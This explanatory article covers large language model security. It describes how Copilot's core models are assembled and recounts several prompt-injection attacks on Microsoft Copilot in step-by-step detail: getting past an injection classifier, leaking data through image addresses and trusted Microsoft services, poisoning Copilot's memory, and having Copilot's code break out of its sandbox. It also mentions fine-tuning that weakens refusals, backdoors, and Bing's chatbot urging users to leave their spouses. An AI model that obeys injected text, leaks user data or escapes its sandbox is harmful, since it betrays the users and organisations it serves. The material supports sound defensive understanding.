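# Large language models as the core of products, and why the security of the model matters

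## What a foundation model is and what securing one means

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies have built these models into office assistants, search engines and coding tools. The company that sells such a product often did not train the model inside it. It rents the model from another company or downloads a copy, then writes ordinary software around it, such as a window to type in, a connection to the user's files, and rules about what the assistant may do.

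Many of these products therefore depend on two companies. The *provider* trains the model and offers it to others. The *product maker* builds the application. Sometimes one company does both. The *core model* is the model that produces a product's answers or actions. Someone who corrupts or tricks the core model may harm people who use the product and have never heard of the provider.

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the general name for such models in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They defined a *foundation model* as any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They chose the word "foundation" because the model is unfinished on its own and serves as a base for other things. Every large language model is a foundation model, but the term also covers models for images, speech, proteins and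 molecules (Stanford HAI, *Reflections on Foundation Models*, 2021). Bommasani and colleagues did not mean the name as praise, and wrote that they could not tell whether these foundations were trustworthy.

### From tokens to a working assistant

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number. An English word averages slightly more than one token. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, repeating this a few thousand times for a long answer.

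The model computes the probabilities through a very large number of multiplications and additions, and the *weights* are the numbers in that calculation that are set during training. Bommasani and colleagues report that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 1.5 billion weights and that its successor, GPT-3, has 175 billion. Nobody writes the weights by hand, or can learn what the model will do by reading through them. For practical purposes the weights are the model, so anyone with a copy of the file that stores them can run the model, and anyone who alters that file changes how the model behaves.

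*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of setting the weights. The model starts with random weights and predicts the hidden next token in a stretch of real text. If it gave the true token a probability *p*, its error on that token (the "loss") is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. The training software then slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this across a vast body of text. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the correct next token. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), pretrained the model to predict the next token in documents, some publicly available (such as internet text) and some licensed.

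*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 with human feedback, a method in which people judge the model's answers and training shifts the weights towards the kind of answer they prefer. This improved GPT-4's scores on factuality and on keeping to the behaviour OpenAI wanted, but on multiple-choice exam questions the pretrained model did as well, on average, as the finished one. So the model's abilities came mostly from pretraining, and fine-tuning did much to determine how it would use them. If the provider allows it, a product maker can also fine-tune a model with examples from its own trade.

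The *prompt* is the text that the model receives before it answers. GPT-3 showed that a plain description of a task in the prompt was often enough to get the task done, with no further training or change to the model's weights. Bommasani and colleagues say nobody had specifically trained for this ability or anticipated it. In a finished product, the prompt usually contains the product maker's standing instructions (the *system prompt*) followed by the user's question, and the software may add documents it has fetched (*retrieval*). The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. Markers can show which part came from whom, and training can teach the model to favour some parts over others, but neither guarantees that the model will treat a fetched document only as information rather than as instructions. The case of Bing and Copilot covers how a real product assembles this sequence.

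According to the dates in endoflife.date's independent tracker, *OpenAI API models*, GPT-4's successors include GPT-4o (May 2024), GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) and, most recently, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (17 November 2026). On 23 October 2026, OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4 itself through its standard *API*, the interface that other companies' software uses to send requests to a model and receive its output.

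### Why product makers rent or download

The most obvious reason is that training one of the most advanced models costs hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's technical report doesn't give enough information to calculate GPT-4's cost, because the company withheld the model's size, the hardware and the amount of computing, citing competition and safety. But according to the report, the training run was so large that OpenAI considered extensive trial and error infeasible. Its engineers trained small models with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing, fitted the curve *L*(*C*) = *aC*<sup>*b*</sup> + *c* to the results, and used it to predict the full model's loss accurately. (*L* is the loss, *C* the amount of computing, and *c* a floor that more computing does not remove.) A firm that only wants an assistant for its accounting software has little reason to take on such a project.

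Renting is cheap by comparison. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* prices Astra, the company's most capable general model, at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. A request with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output therefore costs 3.6 cents, and a million such requests a month cost $36,000. At that rate, $100 million would last more than two hundred years. Smaller models cost far less. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists GPT-6 Luna at 10 cents per million tokens of input and 50 cents per million tokens of output, which brings the same monthly bill to $450. These figures slightly understate the cost of renting, since a long task can use many times more tokens than a short question, but renting is still cheaper after any plausible correction.

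The third choice is an *open-weight* model, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. OpenAI has offered two since August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The product maker supplies its own computers and can keep the model for as long as it likes, whereas a company that rents a model can use it only until the provider retires it. When OpenAI retires a model, it also shuts down the versions that customers have fine-tuned from it on the same day. From January 2027, its remaining customers will no longer be able to start new fine-tuning jobs through its self-service system.

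The choice also determines who does which security work. A company that rents a model has to trust the provider to guard the weights and fix faults. A company that downloads one has to check that the file is the one the provider published, since someone may have tampered with it in transit. If the provider later fixes a fault, the company still has the faulty version until it replaces its copy.

### What there is to protect

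Security engineers traditionally protect three properties of a system: integrity, confidentiality and availability. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) applies them to products built on language models.

*Integrity* means that something is as it should be and that nobody has tampered with it. For a model, this means that the weights are the ones the provider meant to release and that the behaviour follows from the instructions of people entitled to give them. Natanzi and Tang extend integrity to the documents a product retrieves and the commands a model sends to other software. A correct model can still give a wrong answer if its prompt contains a doctored document.

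*Confidentiality* means that secrets stay secret. Users' secrets include their messages and files. The product maker's include its system prompt and perhaps passwords that the software needs. The provider's include its training data and the model's weights, unless it publishes the weights. Natanzi and Tang advise against keeping anything valuable in a system prompt, since a determined user may get the model to repeat it.

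*Availability* means that the model answers when the product needs it. An attacker can flood it with requests or send very long inputs that tie up the machines. A variant called a denial-of-wallet attack runs up the product maker's bill. For a company that rents its model, availability also depends on the provider's decisions. In *Deprecations*, its list of retired models, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster withdrawal.

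Natanzi and Tang think the three traditional properties are too few for language models and add five: safety, privacy, fairness, accountability, and control over what a model does on a user's behalf. They have a point, because a model can explain how to make a poison without leaking a secret or suffering an outage. This can still be classed as an integrity failure, since the model has departed from the behaviour its provider trained into it, but an engineer learns little from that label about what went wrong.

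### Attacks and ordinary errors

Three attacks matter most for what follows, and they strike at different points in a model's life.

- **Data poisoning** means planting material in training data in order to change what the model learns. It acts during pretraining or fine-tuning, before the model reaches users, and its effect stays in the weights.
- **An adversarial attack** is an input that someone has designed to make a trained model behave wrongly. It acts while the model is in use and leaves the weights untouched.
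- **Model extraction** means learning a model's hidden weights or design from its outputs. It also acts while the model is in use, typically through many requests to the API, and it takes something from the provider without changing what other users receive.

People often confuse two kinds of adversarial attack, jailbreaks and prompt injection. A *jailbreak* gets a model to do what its provider trained it to refuse. *Prompt injection* gets a model to treat text it was only supposed to process, such as an email, as an instruction. The damage depends heavily on the product. Natanzi and Tang point out that a jailbreak may yield a page of forbidden text in a chatbot with no access to anything, while in an assistant connected to other software the same trick can become a command to send or delete something. Attackers also combine methods. For example, an attacker who plants instructions in a document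 that a product will later retrieve corrupts data without changing the model's weights, and the attack works as prompt injection.

Many failures involve no attacker. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it warned that the model "hallucinates", or states false things as fact, and makes mistakes in reasoning. Faults in maintaining a model can also spread to the products built on it. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both released three days earlier, handled pictures. It advised customers whose products used images to rerun their tests.

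Natanzi and Tang reserve "attack" for a deliberate act by an adversary, and use "vulnerability" for a weakness that someone can exploit or that can cause a failure by accident. The same weakness can therefore cause failures both in ordinary use and under attack, but at different rates. A model that fails on one ordinary request in ten thousand looks dependable, but an attacker who finds that request can send it repeatedly. Good results on everyday questions are thus weak evidence about security, and a provider that wants to know how its model stands up to an adversary has to test it with inputs chosen to break it.

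### The claim that defects are inherited

Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2021 that security matters most in the model itself. They pointed to what they called homogenization, the reuse of a few foundation models, such as Google's BERT, which by then were the basis of almost all leading language systems. An adapted model starts from the foundation model's weights, so any flaw in them passes to every model adapted from it, which makes the foundation model a single point of failure. Nobody understands the weights well, so nobody can list the flaws in advance. Stanford HAI named security risks among the harms that could spread from a foundation model to its adaptations, but added that a repair to the foundation model can benefit everything built on it.

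The argument is logically persuasive, but "every" is a strong claim. *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (Chen, Raj and colleagues, 2024) defends a later form of the argument and cites a 2022 finding that fine-tuned models inherited adversarial weaknesses and backdoors about half the time. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. That rate is well short of every case, but it is still alarming for anyone who builds on a model of unknown origin. The paper also warns that fine-tuning may hide a defect without removing it, so a clean result afterwards is little reassurance. Adaptation can even introduce defects that the foundation model never had. In one experiment the paper cites, ten training examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, were enough to weaken a model's safety training.

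The argument also applies, though differently, to today's products built on rented models. Bommasani and colleagues wrote largely about models that people had adapted by further training. A product maker that sends requests to the provider's API usually has no altered copy. Its product runs on the same weights as its competitors' products, so a defect in those weights is present in all of them. Whether the defect reaches the user also depends on the rest of the product. The product maker's software may filter out an attack before the model receives it, or it may give the model access to private files and so turn a small weakness into a serious one. Bommasani and colleagues noted that the model is only one component of an AI system, and Natanzi and Tang place much of the risk in the other components.

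Inheritance is therefore best treated as a hypothesis with two parts. The first is that a defect in a core model is also present in the products built on it, and the second is that the defect harms the users of those products. The first part is close to certain when products share the same weights, but much less certain after fine-tuning. The second depends on the product, and incidents and experiments of the past few years, from poisoned training data to a faulty update, have tested it.

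## How Microsoft built GPT-4 into Bing and Copilot

Microsoft put GPT-4 into a product before OpenAI had announced the model. In early February 2023 it began a preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot that could answer questions and write text. Neowin reports that Microsoft at first talked about a model of its own called Prometheus and did not confirm that Bing used GPT-4. OpenAI unveiled GPT-4 on 14 March, and Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, confirmed the same day that Bing was running on it. GeekWire quotes a post in which he told users that anyone who had tried the preview in the previous five weeks had already used an early version of the model.

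Mehdi said that Microsoft had customised GPT-4 for search and promised that Bing would benefit as OpenAI improved the model. According to Fortune (2023), the customised chatbot still sometimes insisted that false information was correct or tried to persuade users to leave their spouses.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's assistant for Word, Excel, Outlook and its other office software, came next. *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Works* (Sanfilippo, 2024) names GPT-4 as Copilot's model and describes how Microsoft connected it to Microsoft Graph, a set of services that gives software access to an organisation's data. Copilot reads a company's emails, files and meetings, so a successful attack on it could expose much more than an attack on Bing's chatbot, which mostly needed the public web.

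### The models in Copilot today

Copilot no longer has a single core model. In 2024, Microsoft was already using different models for different features and replacing a model when it found a better one (Microsoft, 2024). A year later, Microsoft employee tannerbriggs (2025) explained in *Understanding foundation model changes in Microsoft 365 Copilot* that software inside Copilot may choose a model for each request based on the task's complexity.

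Microsoft began adding OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, to Copilot on 20 November 2026. Microsoft's *Available today* (2026) lists Sol for Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Copilot Chat, Copilot Cowork (which carries out longer tasks) and Copilot Studio (where companies build their own assistants). Most customers get Astra only in Cowork and Studio. Copilot also runs on models from Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. Claude Fable 5.2 arrived in Cowork and Studio on 11 November, and Office Watch's *GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Copilot* (2026) reports that users of the main Office apps could choose Claude Sonnet 5.5 from early October. Microsoft also trains its own models, and Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, reports that it now uses them for some features in place of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

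It also matters who runs the computers. Microsoft runs many OpenAI models itself on Azure, its cloud service, and says that data sent to models it hosts does not leave the company. Anthropic works as a *subprocessor*, an outside company that handles customers' data for Microsoft under Microsoft's contract terms. In August 2025, tannerbriggs assured customers that OpenAI was not a subprocessor and received none of their data. But *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot’s Risk Profile* (Berry, 2026) reports that Microsoft made OpenAI a subprocessor for some Copilot services in June 2026, so OpenAI's own computers can now handle some requests. Azure remains the default, and administrators can switch the new service off. Berry adds that it is unclear how users will tell the two versions apart in Copilot's model menu.

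The defaults vary by country as well. In January 2026, Microsoft turned Claude on for most business customers but left it off in the United Kingdom and the European Union unless an administrator turned it on. It is due to be on by default in the United Kingdom from 9 December (Constantin, 2026, *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*). *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (Lamanna, 2026) announced that Microsoft will bring Claude under its commitments to keep European customers' data in the region.

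Two people who use Copilot may depend on different core models, and a defect in Claude affects only those whose requests go to Claude. This makes Copilot less vulnerable to a flaw in any one model than Bing was in 2023. But Microsoft now has to trust more providers, and some features use several models for one task. For example, Microsoft says that Researcher, a Copilot feature that writes reports, can produce a draft with one model and improve it with another. An error in either model could then affect the report.

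### One request, from the mailbox to the screen

Suppose an office manager types into Copilot, "Summarise this week's emails from our packaging supplier." She controls the wording of the message, but her employer controls whether she can use Copilot at all. Microsoft uses ordinary software to apply the employer's existing rules on signing in and on approved devices.

The message goes to the *orchestrator*, a program that coordinates the rest of the work. Connell's *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Works* explains that the orchestrator combines the message with a system prompt. Users never see this prompt, which contains rules about what the model may and may not do. Microsoft controls the prompt, and ordinary software adds it, but the rules work only if the model follows them.

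The orchestrator then has to retrieve the emails. Microsoft calls this step *grounding*, which means connecting a request to real information through retrieval. Copilot searches the user's data through Microsoft Graph and adds what it finds to the prompt. This is again ordinary software, and it lets Copilot fetch only what the signed-in user already has permission to read. Copilot cannot open the finance director's mailbox for the office manager if she lacks access to it herself. Her employer sets those permissions, so if it has carelessly given her access to the salary files, Copilot can read them too.

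The permission check determines whether the user may read an email, but not whether the email is safe to give to the model. The supplier wrote the text, and anyone who knows the user's address can send her more. A stranger's words can therefore enter the same prompt as Microsoft's instructions and the user's question. Researchers have made Copilot leak data this way.

Retrieval can also send information out. If a request needs the web and the employer allows web searches, Copilot sends a short query to Bing, which operates outside the protected service that holds the company's files. Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* gives an example from Copilot Chat, a version that uses the same orchestrator but cannot search a user's mailbox. A user uploads a document about clean energy strategy and asks whether the company Fabrikam has announced a similar approach. Copilot Chat searches Bing for "Fabrikam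 clean energy policy announcements". It doesn't send the document, but the query reveals the document's main theme. Microsoft limits the harm by leaving out the names of the user and employer.

The orchestrator then sends the assembled prompt to the core model, which reads the instructions, the question and the emails together and writes a summary. Only this step requires a large language model. The provider set the model's weights, Microsoft decides which models to offer, and the employer and user can narrow the choice, but none of them can be certain in advance what the model will write.

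Microsoft lists several steps between the model's summary and the screen: more retrieval, checks for harmful content, security and privacy reviews, and generating commands for other software. Microsoft controls these checks, while the employer sets some of its own data policies. In a 2024 description, Microsoft also said that Copilot blocks prompt injection and detects protected material, such as copyrighted text. These filters are useful, but Natanzi and Tang point out that attackers can get past filters by changing the language, formatting or characters of a text while keeping its meaning.

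In Copilot Chat, the orchestrator also stores the prompt and the response before the user sees the answer, so the employer can audit them later. Without this log, the employer may never learn what the model read or wrote, though logging does not stop an attack.

Finally, the app displays the summary, and the office manager may notice errors if she checks it against the emails. If she had asked Copilot to do something, the model's output would have become a command. Practical 365's *Deep Dive into Copilot for Microsoft 365* describes an early design in which Microsoft added a small language of permitted commands to the prompt. The model used it to propose actions in Word or Excel, and ordinary software performed them. Today Copilot Cowork uses Anthropic's models for tasks across Outlook, Teams and other apps. A bad command is riskier than a bad summary because it could send an email or change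 a file before anyone has looked.

### Four ways to adapt a core model

Microsoft could make GPT-4 useful for office work without training it again. The request above used a system prompt and retrieval, and it could also have used tools. Fine-tuning is a fourth way to adapt the model, and a product maker can combine all four.

The system prompt is the quickest part to change, because the next request can use the new text. A product maker can use it to set the assistant's tone, list subjects to avoid, or require summaries to list dates first. However, it gives the model no knowledge beyond what it contains, and it cannot enforce a rule the way a permission check can.

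Retrieval gives GPT-4 information it could not have learned in pretraining, such as what a supplier wrote on Tuesday. Microsoft lists emails, files, chats, meetings and web pages among Copilot's sources. A product maker can choose the sources, update them at any time and remove a document that turns out to be wrong. It can also show citations so that users can check an answer. However, it has less control over what other people write in those sources.

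*Tools* are functions of other software that the model can request, such as a calendar or a program that sends email. The product maker describes each tool in the prompt. If the model produces a request in the right form, ordinary software either carries it out or rejects it. The product maker has a great deal of control over tools because it can withhold a tool, limit it to certain files or require the user to approve each action. A jailbreak cannot make the model use an email tool that the product maker never connected.

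Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. It suits behavior that is easier to demonstrate than to describe, such as classifying customer complaints the way a particular company does. Microsoft lists fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini among the models behind its Dynamics 365 and Power Platform business software.

None of these methods lets a product maker inspect the weights of a rented model. System prompts, retrieval and tools work entirely through the model's input and output text. A customer who fine-tunes a model through a provider's service uploads examples and can then use the altered model, but the provider keeps the weights.

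Microsoft is unusual in that it runs many OpenAI models on its own computers. A typical company that rents a model for its product doesn't hold the model itself. Having the weights is of limited help, though, because nobody can predict a model's behaviour by reading them.

According to tannerbriggs, Microsoft has people try to break Copilot and scans it for vulnerabilities before introducing a new model. In the same post, tannerbriggs advises customers against starting a new risk assessment whenever the model changes, because data handling and the surrounding safety systems stay the same. This advice is reasonable for permissions and storage but much weaker for the model's behaviour, since a new version can respond differently to the same prompt.

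### Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards

A model refuses dangerous requests because its provider trained it to, and that training is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. Suppose a product maker fine-tunes a model on 500 good replies to insurance claims. Training adjusts the weights to make those replies more likely. Unless someone adds examples of refusals, nothing in this process rewards the model for continuing to refuse a request for malware, so it may unintentionally get worse at refusing as it gets better at insurance.

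Fine-tuning on only ten examples can cause this damage, as an experiment cited by Chen and colleagues showed. Most businesses would use far more examples for a serious project, so keeping a fine-tuning job small is no protection. The experiment is at least two years old, though, and its result may not apply to the models in Copilot today. It also does not mean that every fine-tuned model is unsafe, because the effect depends on the model and the examples.

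Natanzi and Tang also consider deliberate attacks at this stage. Someone who can supply the fine-tuning data, or an *adapter* (a small file of extra weights that modifies a model), may weaken the model's refusals or plant a hidden trigger. They recommend repeating the safety tests after fine-tuning, scanning adapters and restricting who can use a provider's fine-tuning service. Repeating the tests seems the most important of these, because a provider's published safety results describe the model as released, and fine-tuning changes its weights.

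A product built on an open-weight model may be several steps removed from the original model. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and software. It traces 2,275 chains in which one developer fine-tuned a model, another fine-tuned the result, and so on. A safeguard can be lost at each step. The study relies largely on what developers chose to disclose, and only 2,008 of the applications named their models, so a product maker may find it difficult to learn where its own model came from.

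### Where an attacker can get in

The ordinary software in these applications has its own weaknesses. Ma and colleagues recorded 1,229 security issues in the software libraries behind the applications and 325 issues of various kinds in the models. These counts probably make the models look safer than they are, because public databases list flaws in libraries, while the researchers had to search user discussions for problems with models. The table below covers only the five entry points that lead to the model, and draws on Natanzi and Tang's account of what different attackers can do.

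| Entry point | Who might reach it | What they could do | Who can best defend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose text ends up in pretraining or fine-tuning data | Poison the data or plant a backdoor | The provider; the product maker for its own fine-tuning data |
| Weights | An insider, or someone who tampers with a download | Steal or alter the model | Whoever stores or distributes the file |
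| API | A customer, or someone using a stolen account | Extract the model through repeated queries, or run up a bill | The provider |
| Retrieved text | Anyone who can email the user, share a file or publish a web page | Inject instructions into the prompt | The product maker, with help from the user's employer |
| User input | Anyone who can use the product | Jailbreak the model or get it to reveal its system prompt | The provider through training; the product maker through filters and limits on tools |

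## Hidden instructions that made Microsoft Copilot leak data

An attacker can reach a product's core model through retrieved text without a password or a copy of the model, and often needs only the victim's email address. Since January 2025, researchers at two security companies have found five attacks that made Microsoft Copilot send a user's private data to an outsider. Microsoft has fixed the flaws behind all five, but the underlying weakness in the models remains.

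### Why a model follows a stranger's text

The core model reads a retrieved email in the same sequence of tokens as its real instructions, so it can't reliably distinguish words from someone authorized to instruct it from words that are only material to work on. In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) similarly describes the risk that the model mistakes data supplied by an attacker for instructions.

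Database programmers have long had a similar problem. If a website inserts a visitor's input directly into a database command, the visitor can type a command of their own. Programmers call this SQL injection, and they can largely prevent it by checking that the input has the expected form or by sending it separately from the command. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that natural language has no fixed form to check. A language model also has no separate channel for data.

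Honest emails often contain instructions too. "Please send the revised invoice by Friday" is an instruction to the office manager, and the model has to understand it as one to summarise it. The model should report the request without carrying it out. The wording alone doesn't determine the right response, which also depends on who wrote the text and what authority the writer has.

A prompt injection is *direct* when the user types the malicious instruction, and *indirect* when a third party hides it in an email, document or web page that the product later reads. The user is the victim of an indirect injection, which Microsoft calls a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA. This kind of attack was known before Microsoft 365 Copilot went on general sale. Reddy and Gujral cite work from 2023 in which hidden text on web pages overrode a chatbot's rules, and mention a similar attack on Bing's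 chatbot.

### EchoLeak, stage by stage

Aim Security, a company that protects AI products, discovered EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account. *Zero-click* means the victim does not have to click on anything. The victim did have to ask Copilot a question, but questions on a range of ordinary office subjects would work.

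The attack began with an email from outside the company. It contained only text, so filters that look for infected attachments had nothing to find. Microsoft also had a classifier, a program trained to spot prompt injections and block them before they reached the core model. The researchers got past it by wording their instructions as if for the human recipient, without mentioning AI. Ravia says that such a classifier is hard to train because good examples of real prompt injections are scarce, and that an attacker can use almost any subject, tone or language.

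The email then sat in the mailbox until the user asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. To make this more likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on common subjects such as staff onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each. They assumed that Copilot's retrieval software cuts long texts into pieces and fetches those closest in meaning to the question, so an email on many subjects would match many questions. Copilot's permission check worked correctly but didn't stop the attack, because the user was allowed to read her own mail. Copilot had no effective rule for keeping outsiders' text separate from the company's own documents.

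Once the email was in the prompt, the model followed its instructions to find the most sensitive information in its context, which could include the chat history and any files or messages that Copilot had fetched. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. The defences at this point were the model's training and its system prompt, and both failed.

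The attacker still had to get the information out. Copilot could not send an email by itself, but it could write a web address on the attacker's site with a secret at the end. Opening that address would send the secret to the attacker's server. To prevent this, Microsoft's software removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but the filter recognised only the usual way of writing a link and missed an alternative notation that works just as well.

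The user would still have had to click the link. The researchers avoided that by having the model write the address as the location of an image, because browsers load images automatically. Microsoft also had a defence against this, a *content security policy*, which lists the sites from which a page may load content. The attacker's site was not on the list, but many of Microsoft's own services were, and one belonging to Teams would fetch any address it received. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the secret in the address.

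The email's instructions also kept Copilot from citing the email as a source. Citations normally let a user check where an answer came from, but here the most suspicious thing the user would have seen was a broken image.

According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft had begun repairs by April 2025 and completed them on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to install anything. Because the product runs centrally, one repair protected every customer, but all of them were exposed until it was finished. Ravia says that, as far as Aim knew, no setting available to a customer's administrators would have prevented the attack.

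EchoLeak worked only because both the model and the ordinary software around it failed. A better link filter or a shorter list of permitted sites would have stopped the leak even though the model followed the instructions in the email. The software flaws also would not have mattered, at least in this attack, if the model had ignored those instructions.

### Links that put words in the user's mouth

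Varonis, a data security company, reported the next three attacks, which all started with a link to a genuine Microsoft website. Many AI products let a web address include a question, which appears in the chat box when the page opens. An attacker can therefore write the question for the victim.

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes the first, which affected the consumer version of Copilot. The victim clicked the link, and Copilot ran the attacker's prompt as if the victim had typed it. Copilot had a safeguard that removed private information from web addresses before fetching them, but it applied only to the first request. The researchers got around it with a prompt that told Copilot to do everything twice. In one test, Copilot removed a secret phrase on the first attempt and sent it on the second.

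The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions, each based on the information it had already received. Closing the chat did not stop the process, and someone who inspected the original link could not tell what information the attacker would request later.

The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) attributes Reprompt to the model's inability to separate the user's instructions from other text. That explains why the model followed the replies from the attacker's server, but it only partly explains the first step, in which the website presented a stranger's text to the model as the user's own. Even a model that perfectly distinguished users from documents would have followed that text. Microsoft could fix this step in ordinary software, for example by requiring the user to read the prompt and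 press Enter.

Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version, but in June 2026 Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, which used the same type of link against it. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, writes that the team was surprised it worked, given the extra protection business products supposedly have. The link opened Copilot's search page and had the model search the user's mailbox and put what it found in the address of an image. An email's title alone could be valuable, since it sometimes contains a security code for signing in.

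Microsoft's software was supposed to turn any such image into harmless plain text, but it did so only after the model had finished its answer. The browser displayed the answer as the model wrote it, so it requested the image before the safeguard took effect. Bing was on the list of permitted sites, and its image search fetched the attacker's address. Taler notes that these last two kinds of flaw are old and well documented, and that the AI component gave an attacker a new way to reach them.

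In August 2026, Varonis published *CoSnitch*, which describes another attack on consumer Copilot. By then, a link could only fill in the chat box, and the user still had to press Enter, but an undocumented setting in the link's address removed this step. The researchers found the setting by questioning Copilot. When it refused to run a prompt automatically, it gave technical reasons. The researchers asked follow-up questions about those reasons, and Copilot named the setting in one of its refusals.

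If a user had connected Copilot to Gmail or Google Drive, the attacker's prompt could make Copilot search those too. In a test, Copilot retrieved an email that contained a password. Copilot then sent the data out through its ordinary feature for fetching and summarising web pages, so the request looked like any other.

CoSnitch also included an attack on Copilot's *memory*, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. The researchers hid instructions in a web page and asked Copilot to summarise it. Copilot produced a normal summary but also saved the instructions to its memory, where they could influence every later conversation. For example, they made Copilot describe a known security flaw as harmless. The victim has to find the entry in the memory settings and delete it, because changing the password does not remove it.

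### ReLeak and the return of the malicious email

In December 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, by then part of the security company Cato Networks, disclosed three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the researchers used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts. As with EchoLeak, the attacks started with an email that Copilot read while answering a normal request, and Microsoft's protection against cross-prompt injection did not stop them.

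Each of the three attacks sent the data out by a different route. In the first, the model put the data in the address of an image, and Bing fetched the image. In the second, Copilot created a file that contained the address, and a Microsoft service that processes files in the background opened it. The researchers did this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that the data could leak even after the chat had ended.

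The third attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs that the model writes. Microsoft runs these programs in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that its documentation described as having no internet access. But according to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, part of the barrier was a group of settings that directed programs through an intermediary. The researchers had Copilot run code that deleted those settings, which let its program connect to the internet directly.

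### Severity, repairs and real attacks

Security specialists usually rate a flaw from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives EchoLeak's score as 9.3, and TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* gives CoSnitch's as 8.8. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft called SearchLeak critical on its own scale but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, while the United States' National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. CVSS scores are lower when the victim has to do something, which may explain part of the gap between SearchLeak and EchoLeak.

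| Attack | Product | What the victim did | Repair complete | CVSS score | Known real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asked an ordinary question | May 2025 | 9.3 | None |
| Reprompt | Consumer Copilot | Clicked a link | By late January 2026 | No score in Varonis's report | None reported |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Clicked a link | By late June 2026 | 6.5 or 7.5 | None reported |
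| CoSnitch | Consumer Copilot | Clicked a link; for the memory attack, asked for a summary of a web page | 18 August 2026 | 8.8 | None |
| ReLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Made an ordinary request | 17 September to 15 November 2026 | 8.6 for the code interpreter flaw | None |

Varonis told Microsoft about CoSnitch in December 2025, so the full repair took about eight months, but Xakep's *Уязвимости в Microsoft Copilot позволяли извлекать данные из подключенных приложений* (2026) reports that the first protective measures arrived in February. According to Punto Informatico, Cato reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, so Microsoft took between four and sixteen weeks to repair each one.

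The table of Copilot's leaks is incomplete. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26129* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, records another flaw, scored 7.5, that let an outsider obtain information from Microsoft 365 Copilot. It is unclear from the short public description whether prompt injection was involved.

The evidence on real attacks is encouraging but limited. Microsoft told Aim that EchoLeak had affected no customers, Varonis saw no sign that anyone had exploited CoSnitch, and Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak. The Varonis reports on Reprompt and SearchLeak mention no victims but don't explicitly rule them out. A theft would also be hard to notice, because the stolen data travels in what looks like a routine request from a Microsoft service. But Aim, Cato and Varonis all sell security products, so they have good reason to publicise an attack on a real company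 if they find one.

Companies already use a milder form of the technique commercially. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in "Summarize with AI" buttons on the web. Clicking one of these buttons sends an AI assistant a prompt to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. This doesn't steal anyone's data, but the user may later receive biased advice about health or money without knowing why.

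### What Microsoft repaired and what it did not

Most publicly known fixes blocked particular routes. After EchoLeak, for example, Microsoft began to strip embedded images and links in the alternative notation from incoming messages, according to Reddy and Gujral. They add that Microsoft reportedly also let customers keep external messages out of some Copilot tasks. This goes further than blocking a route, because text that never enters the prompt cannot influence the model.

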